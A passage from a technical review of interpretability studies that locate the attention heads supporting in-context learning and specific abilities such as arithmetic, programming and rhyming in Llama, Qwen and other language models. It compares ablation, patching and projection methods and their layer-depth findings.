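A single set of heads can also work reasonably well for all the tasks. Park and Rhee trained one set of weights on all 57 tasks together, while keeping separate averages for each task. Accuracy was 75.3%, almost the same as with ten examples in the prompt. On average, then, one choice of heads seems to provide nearly all the benefit the model normally gets from examples. Weights trained separately for each task reached 90.0%, and Park and Rhee interpret the gap as evidence for task-specific heads. The shared weights might have done better with more training, since they were trained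 for 1,000 steps, or about 18 per task.

### Would another run select the same heads?

With about half the heads selected, two unrelated selections would share about half their heads by chance. Many different selections might also work equally well for the same task, in which case finding different heads for two tasks would be weak evidence that the tasks depend on different heads. The simplest check would be to train the weights for one task several times and compare the selected heads. Park and colleagues repeated their accuracy measurements with three random seeds but don't report how much the selected heads overlapped.

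Their other results suggest that the selection is far from unique. SITE scored 81.5% when they restricted it to the first ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and 84.9% when they restricted it to the next eleven. The two selections share no heads, yet both scored higher than putting ten examples in the prompt. Training also doesn't always find the best set of heads. On the task of picking the alphabetically first of three words, the heads selected for the five-word version worked much better than those selected for the three-word version.

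Repeated searches with other selection methods sometimes agree and sometimes don't. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), five runs selected identical heads when the order of material in the prompt was fixed. When the order was random, two of the runs selected nine different heads between them and shared only five. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), three searches for the connections behind a model's concept of animacy overlapped by at least 80%. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), which studied connections between learned features instead of heads, the overlap was 58% to 77%, although the effect on the model's behaviour hardly changed. These results don't establish how stable SITE is, but similar behaviour is weak evidence that two searches found the same components.

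Separately trained copies of a model can differ even more. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. They looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient to carry the answer to a task. That set had one head in one copy and five in another, although the two copies had similar accuracies (99% and 97%). So even if a task uses a definite set of heads in one model, it may use a different number in another model with the same design.

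### Finding heads by removing random groups

Ablation gives more direct evidence that a model depends on particular heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for heads whose removal harms one ability while leaving others mostly intact. They studied mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming in six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The study concerns general abilities, not learning from examples, so a head needed for the math benchmark GSM8K may have nothing to do with in-context learning.

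To avoid testing every head separately, the researchers removed random groups of heads, measured accuracy each time, and worked out which heads best explained the drops. Suppose a model normally scores 80%. It scores 50% without heads A and B, 79% without A and C, and 51% without B and D. The simplest explanation is that removing B lowers accuracy by about 30 points and removing the others has almost no effect.

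The same results also fit a more complicated explanation in which A and D each contribute about 30 points and removing C *improves* the score by 29. The method selects the simpler explanation because it assumes sparsity, which means that only a few heads matter much for any one ability. It also assumes additivity, which means that the loss from removing several heads is about the sum of their individual effects.

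With $M$ evaluations, let $y_i$ be the accuracy in evaluation $i$, and let $\Phi_{ih}$ be 1 if that evaluation removes head $h$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers estimate the effect $x_h$ of removing each head by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_h \Phi_{ih}x_h\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_h |x_h|,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy with no heads removed. The first term rewards a good fit to the measured accuracies. The second penalises every non-zero effect, so most estimates shrink to zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

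This takes very little compute. For GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers ran 100 evaluations of 100 questions each, removing about 20 heads each time. They balanced the groups so that every head was removed about equally often, but each was removed in only about two evaluations, so the estimates for individual heads are noisy.

The additivity assumption is also doubtful if heads can compensate for each other. Suppose removing either of two heads has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 40 points. If each head is missing from two evaluations out of 100, there is only about a 4% chance that both are ever missing from the same one, so the method will usually miss the pair.

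A comparison with slower searches suggests that this is a real problem. One search tested each head once by removing it, then took the five with the largest effects. Another removed the most damaging head and retested the rest, repeating this until it had five. If heads' effects added up and there were no noise, both searches would choose the same heads. But removing the five from the repeated search lowered the rhyming score by 59.3 points, compared with 43.4 for the five from the single pass, and the GSM8K score by 55.4 points, compared with 47.9. Noise may explain some of the difference, but a head's effect seems to depend on which others are still present.

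### How specific the heads are

Despite these weaknesses, the method found heads with large and selective effects. Removing the top five GSM8K heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6 points, from 78.5, but lowered its average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. These benchmarks were HellaSwag, the harder ARC science questions, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

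Removing just two heads, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, lowered performance by 35 points, which was most of the loss. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already found the same two heads by examining how the model does arithmetic. The layer 16 head tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the layer 15 head to the second, so these heads seem to supply the numbers while other components do at least part of the calculation. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also found that a model did poorly when they kept the heads for a task but removed most of the others.

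The mathematics heads mattered on more than one dataset. Disabling the five heads that the researchers found with GSM8K's word problems lowered the score on a test of plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. Disabling the five they found with plain arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Similarly, disabling heads found with one programming test, MBPP, lowered the score on another, HumanEval, by 15.9 points. The heads are therefore unlikely to be tied to the wording of one test.

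The evidence for exactly five heads per ability is much weaker. The researchers used four search methods on each ability in Llama-3.1-8B. Only two heads appeared in all four lists for GSM8K, and only one each for programming, swearing and rhyming. With 100 evaluations, the fast method found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when the researchers removed each head in turn.

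The small overlap between the final lists for the four abilities is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, because lists made up mostly of noise wouldn't overlap much either. The one or two recurring heads are better evidence, because they turned up in different searches and, for mathematics at least, removing them has a large effect.

The swearing results are also hard to interpret. The test counts the swear words a model produces in answer to 12 requests, such as one for words to filter out of a website. Removing a single head from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the count by 81.8%. That head might help produce swear words, but removing it might also make the model more likely to refuse or to censor its answer.

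### Are abilities more localised in larger models?

The researchers conclude that larger models depend more on a few heads for each ability. The table shows how many points each model lost without its top five heads and, in brackets, the loss as a percentage of the model's original score.

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 22.8 (69%) | 6.9 (21%) | 73.0 (73%) | 32.7 (79%) |
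| Llama, 3 billion | 40.8 (62%) | 10.4 (23%) | 36.0 (36%) | 20.1 (30%) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.6 (52%) | 11.7 (20%) | 80.0 (80%) | 18.3 (28%) |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 31.7 (50%) | 49.0 (91%) | 21.8 (22%) | 17.4 (60%) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 60.5 (73%) | 34.9 (93%) | 61.2 (61%) | 27.7 (71%) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 23.3 (51%) | 36.0 (100%) | 32.6 (33%) | 30.1 (53%) |

The effect of model size is mixed. Among the Llama models, the bigger ones lose more points on GSM8K, but the smallest loses the largest share of its original score. Rhyming is more localised in the smallest Llama model by either measure. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is more affected than the 14-billion-parameter one on GSM8K and swearing. Differences between families are often larger than differences between sizes, especially for programming.

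Some of these figures are unreliable. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model originally scored 45.8% on GSM8K, far below the 82.6% of a smaller Qwen model, so the scoring may have rejected many of its correct answers. Results for swearing varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 points in each of the two larger Qwen models.

Two observations do favour the researchers' conclusion. Five heads are about 1% of the heads in the smallest Llama model and 0.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one, so if removing five heads caused an equal loss in both, the ability would be more concentrated in the larger model. The mathematics heads also transfer better between tasks in larger Llama models. Removing the five GSM8K heads lowered the score on plain arithmetic by only 2 points in the 1-billion-parameter model, but by more than 50 in the 3-billion-parameter one. The smallest model may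 not have heads that serve both kinds of problem.

WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, gave almost the opposite result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no small group of heads whose removal did much damage. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing a single head lowered scores in all three subjects and reduced MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%, about the level of guessing. Scores on GSM8K and most of the other tests barely changed.

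The researchers suggest that this head helps the model answer questions in a particular multiple-choice format. It doesn't seem to store knowledge of any one subject. The score on the ARC science questions didn't fall, so the head isn't needed for every multiple-choice test. A head can therefore look specific to a subject when it is specific to how the test presents the questions.

### Heads that many abilities need

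The same study also found "universal heads", which affect many abilities at once. They occur in all three Llama models and the two larger Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. The researchers excluded them from the lists of task-specific heads before measuring the effects. This filtering partly explains the small losses on general benchmarks, and an ability may need universal heads as well as its task-specific ones.

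Llama-3.1-8B has three universal heads, and removing head 29 in the second layer does the most damage. The table gives the change in points after removing each head by itself. The mathematics, programming and language figures are each averages over two tests, and the language tests are swearing and rhyming.

| Head removed | Mathematics | Programming | Language | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
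| Head 31, first layer | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Head 29, second layer | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Head 31, second layer | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |

The loss of 37.9 points lowers the average on the general benchmarks to about 34%, where guessing would give about 31%. So a single head can matter more than the five best mathematics heads combined, even for mathematics.

"Universal" is still slightly too strong, because removing head 29 didn't harm swearing or rhyming. Removing head 31 in the second layer lowered the HellaSwag score by 47.8 points but the MMLU score by only 0.2.

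The errors suggest that these heads support basic operations rather than particular skills. Without head 29, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On MBPP, it wrote the same function for finding prime numbers whatever the question was, and on HumanEval it produced only a string of backticks. On multiple-choice tests, it gave every option an extremely low probability. A model in this state will fail almost any test, so these failures are poor evidence that the head contributes to learning from examples.

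One possible explanation involves the start-of-text marker, the first token in the input. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token when no other token is relevant, a pattern called an attention sink. The researchers found that head 31 in the first layer attends overwhelmingly to this marker, and they suggest that it may help set up the sink for later heads. If so, removing this head could disturb heads throughout the model. However, they examined attention patterns only briefly, and removing a different head did the most damage.

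Zero ablation may also exaggerate the importance of a head that always attends to the first token, because its output is nearly constant. The researchers tried mean ablation only on the five GSM8K heads, so it's unclear how many of the universal heads would still look essential under mean ablation.

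## Which layers hold the important heads, and why measures disagree

The universal heads are in the first two layers of their models, and the two main arithmetic heads of Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 15 and 16. In OPT-66B, the strongest prefix-matching heads are at layer 31 or later. These layer numbers are hard to compare because the models have from 6 to 80 layers. Dividing a head's layer number by the number of layers in its model gives its relative depth, which runs from about 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

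Layer 31 of OPT-66B is near the middle of the model's 64 layers, at a relative depth of 31/64, or 0.48. Layer 41 is at 0.64. The arithmetic heads are at 15/32 and 16/32, or 0.47 and 0.50. Their layer numbers count from 0, and counting from 1 would add 0.03 to each depth. The convention matters more in Pythia-70M, which has six layers, because a shift of one layer changes the depth by 0.17.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) divides in-context learning into two parts. To classify a film review from examples, a model has to recognise that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and work out which of the two fits this review. The paper's task-recognition heads promote the whole set of labels, and its task-learning heads favour the right label over the others.

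The table's positions for OPT-66B come from Bansal and colleagues, those for the 12 smaller models from Yin and Steinhardt, those for Llama-3-8B from Yang and colleagues, and those for Llama-3.1-8B from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

| Model | Measure | Kind of head | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Gradient score | Important on 14 tasks | Intermediate | Around the middle |
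| OPT-66B | Prefix matching on random tokens | Induction | 31 onward | 0.48 to 1 |
| OPT-66B | Copying score | Copying | Mostly 41 onward | 0.64 to 1 |
| 12 models, up to 7 billion parameters | Prefix matching on random tokens | Induction | Early-middle | Up to about the middle |
| The same 12 models | Patching at the last token | Function-vector | Slightly deeper | Slightly deeper |
| Llama-3-8B | Attention to the examples' labels | Induction | 16.7 on average | 0.52 |
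| Llama-3-8B | Projection onto the labels | Task-recognition | 26.2 on average | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zero ablation | Arithmetic | 15 and 16 | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zero ablation | Universal | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.03 |

### What the common scale settles

Bansal and colleagues describe the layers of OPT-66B from 31 on as "upper", while Yin and Steinhardt find induction heads in "early-middle" layers. Much of this conflict is only in the wording, because layer 31 is just before OPT-66B's midpoint. For the same reason, the gap between the model's "intermediate" important heads and its "upper" induction heads is smaller than the labels suggest.

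Some of the difference remains. The prefix-matching heads of OPT-66B extend from the middle layers towards the end, whereas those of the smaller models mostly don't. The averages that Yang and colleagues report for six models suggest that the cause is more likely to be model family than model size. The table converts their figures for the top 3% of heads of each kind to relative depth.

| Model | Layers | Induction | Task-learning | Task-recognition |
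|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Yi-34B | 60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The larger Qwen model has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its induction heads are only 0.03 deeper. Among the Llama models, the smallest has the deepest induction heads. The difference in depth between the two Qwen models and the Llama models is much larger than this.

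Yang and colleagues also define induction heads somewhat differently from Yin and Steinhardt. They score each head by adding up its attention from the last colon of the prompt to the labels of all the examples. A head that attends to the labels for any reason scores well, even if it wouldn't continue a repeated string of random tokens.

An average depth near 0.5 is also weak evidence that heads cluster in the middle, because heads drawn at random from all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would average about 0.5. The induction heads could therefore be spread through most of the model. The average of 0.82 for task-recognition heads is much less likely to arise by chance. It falls to 0.73 when Yang and colleagues take the top 10% of heads instead of the top 3%, so the strongest task-recognition heads sit in later layers, on average, than the weaker ones.

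Universal heads are in the first or second layer whether the model has 16 layers or 48, so their position seems to depend on distance from the input rather than relative depth. The models aren't all independent evidence for this, though. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and all three universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B have the same layer and head numbers as universal heads in Llama-3.2-1B. The smaller models probably inherited them. The Qwen models are better independent evidence, and the two that have a universal head each have it in the first layer.

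Heads that each serve one ability do not share a common depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the head that all four search methods found for programming is in layer 24 (relative depth 0.75), the one for swearing is in layer 11 (0.34), and the one for rhyming is in the first layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the head that several multiple-choice tests depend on is also in the first layer.

Even the mathematics heads sit at different depths in different models. In Qwen2.5-3B, three of the five are in layer 27, at a depth of 0.75. (This depth is based on the model's actual 36 layers. The study lists 32, but names heads in layers 32 and 33.) In Qwen2.5-7B, four of the five are in the first two layers. These lists are noisy, but they give no reason to expect mathematics heads in the middle of every model.

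### Why the measures favour different layers

The gradient score is the broadest measure because it counts any influence a head has on the loss, at any token of the prompt. A map based on it mixes heads with quite different functions, from processing the examples to adjusting the final answer.

Patching at the last token is narrower. It scores a head on the task information it delivers to the place where the answer will appear, so it misses heads that prepare this information earlier, at the arrow or colon of an example. Todd and colleagues also found that a code for the task has little effect if it arrives in late layers, so it makes sense that function-vector heads lie somewhere before those layers.

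Yang and colleagues measure a head's output against the labels directly. Each label $y$ has an output vector $u_y$, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises the label's logit. If $a_h$ is the head's output at the last token and $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the labels' vectors, the two scores are

$$R_h = \lVert P a_h \rVert, \qquad L_h = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a_h \cdot (u_y - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a_h \rVert},$$

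where $y$ is the right label and $y'$ runs over the wrong ones. $R_h$ is the task-recognition score and $L_h$ the task-learning score.

For example, let "positive" have the vector (1, 0, 0) and "negative" (0, 1, 0), and suppose the review is positive. A head with output (3, 3, 0) raises both labels equally, so its recognition score is 4.2 and its learning score is 0. A head with output (0.3, −0.3, 2) has little effect on the labels, so its recognition score is only 0.4, but that effect favours the correct label, so its learning score is 1.4.

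A head with output (0, 0, 5) has a recognition score of zero. But the third direction might represent that the task is sentiment classification, and a later FFN might use it to raise the logits of both labels. The head would then be essential for recognising the task, and the projection would miss it. Heads near the output have fewer components after them to translate their output in this way, so they have to write in terms of the output words to have much effect. This is one reason projection favours late heads.

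The scoring formulas may also explain some of the distance between task-recognition heads and the others. The recognition score is a raw length, and transformers tend to write larger vectors in later layers, where the residual stream has grown. The learning score divides by the length of the projection, which removes the advantage of later layers, and the task-learning heads lie at about the same depth as the induction heads.

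The late heads do matter, however. When Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of task-recognition heads from Llama-3-8B, the share of its answers that were valid labels, correct or not, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points but the share of valid labels by only about 10. The model seems to need the late heads to answer with one of the labels, but this doesn't show that it first recognises the task in those layers.

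Yang and colleagues say their result partly challenges Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads are only slightly deeper than induction heads. The challenge is weak because the two studies select heads by different criteria. Both findings would be right if a head in the middle layers delivered a code for the task and a head at relative depth 0.82 turned that code into support for particular words.

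Ablation picks out early heads because their output reaches every later layer, directly or through other components. Removing a head in the second layer, for example, can therefore disrupt the whole model. Patching would miss such a head if the head does the same thing on both prompts, and projection would miss it because it doesn't write anything resembling an answer.

It's less clear why no such heads stand out in OPT-66B. Bansal and colleagues removed heads only in groups, so they could have missed the effect of removing a single one. The model did almost as well without the lowest-ranked 60% of its heads, so any head whose removal ruins most tasks would have to be in the top 40%.

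Two measures can also rank heads in the same layers highly but differ on which heads those are. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) ranked the heads of four models in two ways. The first used patching, the method used to find function vectors. The second compared each head's outputs on 1,050 prompts and favoured heads whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a concept, such as "antonym", even if the prompts presented it differently.

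The two measures' average scores followed similar patterns across layers, but their top-20 lists shared only one head in Llama-3.1-8B, none in Llama-3.1-70B, four in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Qwen2.5-72B. Two studies that both report important heads in the middle layers may therefore have found almost entirely different heads.

### Finding where the model no longer needs the examples

A heat map of scores shows which heads matter but not which tokens they attend to. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia, Mueller and Duh tested when heads need to attend to the examples by blocking that attention from a chosen layer onward. The model processes the prompt normally up to that layer, but from there on, heads can use only what earlier layers have already stored at the query and the tokens that follow.

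If the model still translates correctly when the examples are blocked from layer 16 on, the earlier layers must have already taken everything it needs from the examples. Sia and colleagues repeated this test with the block starting at each layer in turn, usually with five examples per prompt, and looked for the layer where performance stopped improving. The tasks were translating between English and French and writing short programs. The prompts marked inputs and outputs only with "Q:" and "A:", so the format didn't reveal the task.

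| Model | Task | Performance levels off | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Translation | About layer 25 of 32 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM-3B | Translation | Layers 15–20 of 30 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English to French | About layer 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | French to English | About layer 13 of 32 | 0.41 |
| StarCoder2-3B | Programming | About layer 19 of 30 | 0.63 |
| StarCoder2-7B | Programming | Layers 20–23 of 32 | 0.63–0.72 |

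As the block moved to higher layers, performance in the Llama models generally jumped from almost nothing to nearly its maximum within a few layers. Llama 2 was poor at programming, however, and improved only gradually on that task. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B levelled off at about the same layer as the original. GPT-Neo has as many layers as Llama-3.1-8B but needed its examples through many more of them, and Sia and colleagues found that neither size nor architecture offered a simple explanation for the difference.

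Heads after this point remain useful. When attention to the sentence the model had to translate was blocked, performance recovered much later, often only a few layers before the end. So the model seems to identify the task from the examples by about the middle, then keeps attending to the sentence while it produces the translation. A gradient map could mark heads in both stages as important without showing which stage each belongs to.

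A training experiment supports this order. Sia and colleagues added a small trainable matrix to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a time and trained it on 800 translated sentences, without instructions. Before training, the model mostly continued in the source language. Training worked best in early to middle layers, before the point where performance levelled off in the blocking test. With only 400 sentences, translation into English succeeded mainly when the matrix was around layers 10 to 15, but translation into French did not succeed at any layer.

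The blocking test also suggests a way to reduce computation. If Llama-3.1-8B can ignore five examples after layer 14, it can skip them in 18 of its 32 layers. The examples make up about five-sixths of the prompt, so this would cut computation by roughly 18/32 × 5/6, or 47%.

A model that no longer needs to attend to the examples may still need most of its heads. Sia and colleagues also trained gates that could switch off individual heads in GPT-Neo and BLOOM during translation, and the gates switched off only about 10% of them. This is far below the 60% or more that OPT-66B could lose, although the 10% figure depends partly on the penalty for open gates. In GPT-Neo, most of the heads switched off were in later layers.

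Llama-3.1-8B can still translate when its attention to the examples is blocked after a depth of about 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with its strongest task-recognition heads having an average depth of 0.81. These heads overlap, mainly in deeper layers, with heads that attend to the examples' labels, and the block would prevent that attention.

The tasks may explain the difference. Once a model has identified the task as translation into French, it can produce the words without the examples, whereas a classifier may need to go back to the examples for the exact labels. Or the late heads may be redundant, reading labels that earlier layers have already copied. Blocking the examples layer by layer on the classification tasks that Yang and colleagues used would help decide between these explanations.

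### Removing random heads from one layer

When removing a group of heads does a lot of damage, the reason may be the layers they are in rather than their function. If the middle layers are generally fragile, removing almost any heads there could lower accuracy. A heat map can't rule this out because it doesn't compare the group with ordinary heads in the same layers.

In an appendix, Yin and Steinhardt test whether the effect of removing heads depends only on their layer. They remove random heads from one layer at a time, measure few-shot accuracy, and plot the results beside those from removing induction and function-vector heads. If only the layer mattered, removing random heads from the layers that hold function-vector heads should lower accuracy as much as removing the function-vector heads themselves.

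The test is most informative when it removes few heads. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so removing 2% of its heads takes about 20, all from the target layer. Removing 20% takes about 205. The target layer can supply only 32 of these, so the other 173 come from other layers, which could account for about five-sixths of the damage.

Matching the layers of the two groups avoids this problem. Crosbie and Shutova did so in Llama-3-8B, where removing induction heads hurt performance on repeated letters far more than removing random heads from the same layers. The heads' layer may account for some of the loss, but the choice of heads within those layers clearly matters.

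### Which models the maps cover

Published head maps cover models from Pythia-70M to ones about a thousand times larger. Opiełka and colleagues mapped two of the largest, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Llama 2 70B and OPT-66B are similar in size. All the models in the tables above date from 2024 or earlier, including those in studies from 2026. All are dense transformers, which use the same FFN for every token in a layer.

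Mixture-of-experts models have several FFNs in a layer and send each token through only a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the models on which Park and colleagues swapped heads between tasks, has this design. Its attention heads work as usual, so the same methods apply. But a head's effect may vary more from prompt to prompt, because its output can change which FFNs process the token.

Hybrid models replace some full attention layers with layers that need less compute, such as ones that attend only to nearby tokens or keep a running summary of the text. Only the remaining full attention layers can contain heads that fetch information directly from distant examples. The relative depth of these heads would depend partly on where the designers put those layers, so the tables may poorly predict their positions in hybrid models.

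The structure of a head also differs slightly between dense models. In OPT-66B, each head has its own queries, keys and values. The Llama and Qwen models in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values and differ only in their queries. The Carnegie Mellon researchers sometimes found several heads for one ability in the same group, including three of the five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.2-1B. Three heads that each appear important may therefore all depend on one important set of keys and values.

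## What is shared across tasks, prompt formats and numbers of examples

When researchers report that two tasks use the same heads, they may mean that these heads carry task information to the end of the prompt in both tasks, that they carry the same information in both, or that the model needs them to learn from examples at all. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a head might carry different information for each task, such as "give the opposite" on an antonym prompt and "give the capital" on a geography prompt. Another head might be essential for both tasks because it reads the query, and be just as essential when the prompt contains no examples.

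### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

Yang and colleagues looked for sharing among their task-recognition and task-learning heads across seven classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt. It helps to rewrite the two scores as angles. Let $\phi_h$ be the angle between the head's output $a_h$ and the space spanned by the labels' vectors. For a task with two labels, let $\theta_h$ be the angle between the part of the output inside that space and the direction from the wrong label $y'$ to the right label $y$. Then

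$$R_h = \lVert a_h\rVert \cos\phi_h, \qquad L_h = \lVert u_y-u_{y'}\rVert \cos\theta_h.$$

The recognition score $R_h$ is high when a head writes a large vector that points towards the labels as a group. The learning score $L_h$ depends only on which label the output favours, not the output's size.

The names describe effects on the output, not the order in which they appear, so recognition need not come first. In all six models, the residual stream favoured the right label over the wrong ones within a few layers, but favoured the labels over unrelated words only much later.

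Yang and colleagues took the top 3% of heads on each score and compared the lists for all 21 pairs of datasets. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied a good deal. Recognition heads also attend more to the labels of the examples, while learning heads attend more to the query.

The clearest figures come from a prompt that combines two tasks, naming a capital and then giving an antonym, as in "France, big → Paris, small". Of the top recognition heads for capitals, 51% were also top recognition heads for antonyms. The figure for learning heads was 31%. Measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list, the overlap was 0.34 for recognition and 0.19 for learning. Each list contained at most a tenth of the model's heads, so unrelated lists would share 10% or less. Learning heads are more specific to their task than recognition heads,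 but the two tasks still share many more of them than unrelated lists would.

Ablation results support this contrast between recognition and learning heads. Llama-3-8B mostly stopped answering with a label without its top recognition heads, but without its learning heads it still gave a label and was just less likely to choose the right one. In the combined prompt, removing one task's recognition heads also hurt performance on the other task, while removing its learning heads had little effect on the other.

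Recognition heads found on one dataset also matter for others. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads found with SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy in the three Llama models fell to nearly zero on MR, RTE and CB. The MR result is unsurprising, because MR also consists of film reviews with the same two labels. RTE and CB are better evidence, because their task is to judge whether one statement follows from another and their labels include "true" and "false". Accuracy fell less on SNLI, even though it has the same labels and prompt template as CB, and on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type. It also fell less overall in the two Qwen models.

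The recognition score may exaggerate how much is shared, because it depends on the size of a head's output. A head that writes large vectors on every task will tend to score highly on every task, whatever the labels are. This is a particular concern for the combined prompt, where the names of capitals and the adjectives each span many directions in the residual stream. Almost any large vector will therefore have a sizeable component in both spaces.

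Yang and colleagues prove that a head's output is unlikely to lie mostly in the label space by chance. But this result depends on $\cos\phi_h$, the share of the output's length that lies there, while their ranking uses the length itself. They also find that the top heads' outputs align closely with the label space, so output size can't be the whole explanation. Ranking heads by $\cos\phi_h$ alone would show how much of the agreement between tasks remains without the effect of size.

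The learning score has the opposite weakness, because it can rank a head near the top even if the head barely affects the labels, as long as that small effect is in the right direction. Such scores are likely to be noisy, and noise would make the lists differ between datasets even if the tasks used the same heads. Scoring the heads twice on separate prompts from one dataset would show how much of the difference could come from noise.

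### What happens when the examples change

Yang and colleagues also altered the examples to check that the two groups of heads do what their names suggest. In one control, they scrambled the letters of each example's text but kept its label, so "I like it: positive" became "tkl iieI: positive". The examples still showed the possible labels, but not which texts they belonged to. Removing the learning heads now made almost no difference to accuracy, while removing the recognition heads still reduced it drastically. This is expected if learning heads match texts to labels, although a model already close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose.

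In another control, Yang and colleagues kept the texts and replaced the labels with digits, such as "0" for "negative" and "1" for "positive". Removing the recognition heads then had little effect, while removing the learning heads hurt performance as much as usual. They take this as further evidence that the groups work independently.

The digit test also limits how general the shared core can be. If recognition heads promoted whatever labels a prompt used, the model should have needed them for "0" and "1" too. Heads found with "positive" and "negative" still mattered when the labels were changed to "favourable" and "unfavourable", though that test removed 10% of the heads instead of 3%. So the same heads seem to work for many word labels but not for arbitrary symbols.

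The hardest result to interpret is that when the labels were reversed, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive", removing the learning heads now *raised* accuracy. If the true sentiment counted as correct, the heads had been making the model follow the reversed examples, and without them it fell back on what it already knew. If the reversed label counted as correct, the heads had been supplying that prior knowledge, which worked against the examples. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise to reversal invalidating the original mapping these heads capture, which sounds more like prior knowledge. "Task learning" would then be a misleading name, because the heads would be applying something the model learned in training.

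Yin and Steinhardt found an overlap of at most 15% between induction heads and function-vector heads, and concluded that the two kinds are mostly distinct, although their scores are correlated. Yang and colleagues also misdescribe this result. They say that Yin and Steinhardt saw the two kinds "overlap strongly", and that this matches their own finding that many induction heads are also recognition heads.

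Yang and colleagues identify induction heads by their attention to the examples' labels, which almost guarantees some overlap with recognition heads. A head that attends to the labels and copies them will push the output towards those labels.

### The same relation in different formats

The seven datasets cover different subjects, but in all of them the model has to answer with a label. Opiełka and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the format. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, past tenses, and causes and effects, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. For example, the model had to give the antonym of "spherical" either by producing "flat" itself or by choosing the letter beside it from four options.

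To see whether the formats rely on the same heads, they ran the usual patching test for function-vector heads, but took each head's average output from one format and inserted it into scrambled prompts in another. The table shows how much this raised the probability of the right answer in Llama-3.1-70B. The last column counts how many of the model's usual top five function-vector heads stayed in the top five.

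| Output taken from | Inserted into | Largest rise from one head | Usual top five found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

The model has 5,120 heads, so two unrelated lists of five would almost never share a head. Head 18 in layer 31 was in the top five every time. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function-vector heads are the main causal carriers in all three formats. This is well supported for the open-ended formats, but no head had much effect when they patched into multiple-choice prompts, so the ranking there is not very informative.

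When the heads were ranked separately for each format, only three were in the top ten for all three formats, and six were in the top ten for multiple choice only. Llama-3.1-70B therefore seems to have a few general-purpose heads, plus others that help with the extra steps multiple choice requires, comparing options and choosing a letter.

Even the shared heads write very different vectors in different formats. The function vector for antonyms in open-ended prompts is nearly orthogonal to the one in multiple-choice prompts, with a cosine similarity close to zero. Function vectors for different relations in the same format have an average similarity of 0.90. The antonym vectors from the two formats remained nearly orthogonal when Opiełka and colleagues used only the three common heads. Function vectors also grouped by format when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter.

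Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no easily accessible part that means "antonym" in every format. The cosine similarities don't quite establish this. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a relation part $c$, all at right angles to one another. The similarity between two relations in the same format, and between the same relation in two formats, would be

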